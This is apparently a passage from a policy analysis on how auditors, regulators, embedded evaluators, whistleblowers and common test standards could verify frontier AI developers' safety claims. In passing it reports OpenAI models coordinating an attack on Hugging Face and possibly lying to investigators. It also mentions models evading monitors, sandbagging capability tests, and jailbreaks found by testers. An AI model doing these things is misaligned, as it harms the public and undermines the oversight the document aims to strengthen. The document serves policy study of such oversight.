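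The Carnegie paper calls the law a first step. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since then, one of the paper's writers has gone to Anthropic, an adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports. Developers and their overseers recruit from the same small group of people who understand this subject well.

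### Auditors with access to unpublished records

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators dropped it to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

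The most detailed proposal since then comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditors would verify a company's safety claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, which the auditors under Illinois's new law do not have to do. They would interview staff and see internal risk assessments, decision logs and records of how the company trained its models. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

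- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more unpublished information and covers the whole company, not just one model. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically feasible yet.

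Even a good audit today can't establish that a developer hid nothing. One missing tool is compute accounting, a reliable record of how a company used its chips. Suppose a developer's chips could do 100 units of work in a quarter, and the models it has shown the auditor account for 70. The auditor can then ask how the developer used the other 30.

The evidence that audits help comes from a few voluntary cases, and the companies that volunteer may not be the ones that most need auditing. METR found in its reviews that Anthropic had published a conclusion without adequate support. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

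An auditor who only confirms that the developer ran its promised tests could also miss a misleading result, just as charity auditors tended to miss misallocated costs. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. Many of these writers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also know how little access evaluators usually get.

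Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could keep it by signing a contract. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against.

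The small number of qualified auditors is another constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI around the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If six large companies need auditors at once, some may end up with firms that know auditing but not AI and that rely mostly on checklists.

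### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

The investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows how hard independent investigation is. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how OpenAI's models had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The models had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which would take one person about 29 working weeks to read at one minute per message.

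The investigators had six days, so they used an OpenAI model for most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied about what it read.

That sum is only 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large under SB 53. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing the biggest companies, but it is a serious problem for a nonprofit that wants to investigate a company without its help.

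Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as failures of financial auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules elsewhere often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to stay under such a limit because there are so few developers. An auditor with six equal clients and no other business would get almost 17% of its fees from each.

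An insurer could pay instead, or a regulator could collect a levy and assign the auditors itself, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work. If five developers each had annual revenue of $10 billion and paid 0.1% of it, the levy would raise $50 million a year. But there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one. They do want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

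California has begun to build part of the system outsiders would need to verify AI safety reports. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organisations that verify AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state must start certifying verifiers by January 2028. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a system with more required audits.

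Auditors also need to know whom they may tell about a problem. A 2025 version of AB 1405 let them disclose a client's information in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. These exceptions help most when an official already suspects a problem.

### Evaluators whom the state assigns

California's AB 1 would take the choice of examiner away from the developer. It is a bill, not a law: Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would also strengthen several parts of SB 53:

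| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Definition of a large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
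| Models used inside the company | Regular summaries of risk assessments | A risk assessment before internal use |
| Outside examiner | None required | State-assigned evaluators at large developers |

The new definition of an incident is meant to cover loss-of-control events like those of summer 2026. The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one.

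An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model that changes every few weeks, whereas an annual audit may soon be out of date. The evaluator could also see warning signs before an incident, such as those California alleges OpenAI missed or ignored before the Hugging Face attack. The main danger is that evaluators may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside, or hope to be hired by the company later. Moving evaluators between companies and requiring a waiting period before they can join one would help, but the waiting period would also make them harder to recruit.

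The bill has powerful support. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Assembly's Speaker is a co-author and that Attorney General Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI safety measures, according to *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026). SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the same legislature, so this bill's provision for embedded evaluators may not survive either.

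### What a regulator could check

A government body with confidential access could do several things that a reader of a system card cannot:

- compare the public summary with the full report, and ask about anything the developer left out or softened;
- run the same test on unreleased models from every developer, so that the results are comparable;
- test a version without safeguards, to learn what the model could do if they failed;
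- use secret information about weapons that a developer's own staff may not have;
- compel answers, as California's Attorney General did with OpenAI.

Some outside verification already works. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues report.

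Verifying safety reports would require a modest number of staff. If six developers each released four major models a year, and five specialists spent six weeks on each model, the work would take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time specialists working 45 weeks a year. Covering incident reports and internal models, and hiring experts in both biology and hacking, might multiply that number several times. The UK's AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is about the right size. The EU's evaluation unit is smaller, with 36 people, but the EU has also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts. According to The Next Web, the panel can issue an alert that activates the European Commission's investigative powers.

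Federal access in the United States is weaker. A June 2026 presidential order created a 30-day window for security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the agencies cannot block a release. A developer could therefore withhold the model it was most worried about.

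Relying on governments alone is risky because they struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and an administration can use inspections against companies it dislikes. The IRS's recent choice of charities to examine has already raised that concern. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private auditors to do most of the examining, while the government sets minimum standards and punishes negligent auditors. Because private auditors cannot compel a developer to answer, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

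### Models that only the company uses

Developers increasingly use their own models to write training code and test other models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks, but it does not require any particular facts about how they use these models. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 items of information to fill this gap. The items cover every model that does such sensitive work inside a company, including models the company also sells to the public.

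| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing they use; any large lead over public models in areas such as hacking |
| Usage | Their tasks; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
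| Safeguards | What monitoring and controls exist; how the developer tried to defeat them; results on tests of misbehaviour and of how easily people can monitor the models |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; which worrying behaviours the developer looks for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

These disclosures would still come from the developer, but several are specific enough to check. If a developer states that experts review 90% of changes to its training process, an auditor can pick 100 changes at random and look for the reviews. Finding reviews for only 60 would be strong evidence that the figure is false. An auditor can't use this kind of test on a statement that the company maintains "appropriate human oversight".

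Publishing the answers could reveal commercial secrets or ways for an attacker to get past the safeguards. A misaligned model might use the same information to evade its monitors. Charnock et al. propose that developers publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. A developer could also delay publication or report only trends. For example, it could state that internal models' share of its computing had risen by half since the previous quarter, without revealing how many chips it owned.

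Confidentiality answers the worry about secrets better than the worry about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may dislike what it learns, but argue that developers benefit from finding dangerous practices early. A company racing its rivals may disagree. Each additional reader is also another possible source of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from company takeovers and cloud security, such as isolated rooms, monitored laptops and splitting the material between several auditors. These make leaks less likely, but they can stop an auditor from combining two documents that reveal a problem only when read together.

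### Employees who know what happened

An employee can reveal something that an auditor would not think to ask about. But SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

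Narrowing the new protection matters because many people help produce a safety report. Suppose a researcher runs a biology test twice and reports the better result. An engineer who maintains the computers notices both runs in the logs, and an editor in the communications department sees a colleague delete the sentence that mentioned the first run. The researcher clearly qualifies for the new protection but has the least reason to complain. The engineer and the editor may have to rely on older laws, which might not cover a report that is misleading but legal.

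AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for staff to tell auditors about withheld information, and financial rewards for doing so. Rewards could attract mistaken or malicious accusations, so someone with access to the records would still have to check each one. Employees and auditors therefore work best together, because employees can tell auditors where to use their right to inspect records.

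### A common rule for one test

All these examiners would find their work easier if developers measured the same things in the same way. The simplest standards would concern format, such as an itemised list of changes to a safety framework. A standard for a capability test would be harder to write, but it would remove much of the freedom that developers now have in choosing tests and interpreting scores. For a test of hacking ability, it might look like this invented example:

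| Choice | Common rule |
|---|---|
| Model | Test the version that will go into use, and one without safeguards |
| Tasks | Use 300 tasks that an outside body writes and keeps secret |
| Resources | Give every model the same tools, time and computing budget |
| Attempts | Make ten attempts at each task; report success on the first attempt and within ten |
| Scoring | Count a success only if an automatic check confirms that the attack worked |
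| Threshold | Treat the model as dangerous unless the 95% confidence interval for first attempts lies wholly below 25% |

The last rule would stop a developer from using a small test to reassure people. If a model succeeds at 20% of 50 tasks, the interval runs from about 9% to 31%, so the developer would have to treat the model as dangerous. If it succeeds at 20% of 300 tasks, the interval is about 15.5% to 24.5%, and the model would pass. A developer that wanted to show its model was safe would have a reason to test it on more tasks.

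Clearer rules may well help, as the 1998 accounting standard on charity mailings seems to have done. AI evaluators already have a first set of standards, AEF-1, which forbids tying their pay to the results and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. But somebody also has to decide what the results mean. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, argues that federal agencies should have the authority to set formal standards and hold companies to them.

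However, a fixed test soon becomes too easy, as METR's hardest software tasks did for Mythos 5. A standard that took three years to write might be obsolete before anyone used it. A single threshold also gives developers a reason to manipulate their results. Just as some charities aimed for a fourth star, developers might aim for a hacking score just below 25%, perhaps by training a model to fail on tasks like those in the test. A model might also learn to recognise a standard test more easily than an unfamiliar one.

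Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly would reduce these problems, although outsiders would then have to trust whoever wrote them. Alternatively, an auditor could combine a common test, which lets readers compare developers, with tests it chooses afresh each time. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, already work this way. They check for known weaknesses, but they also look for new ones and for small flaws that become dangerous in combination.
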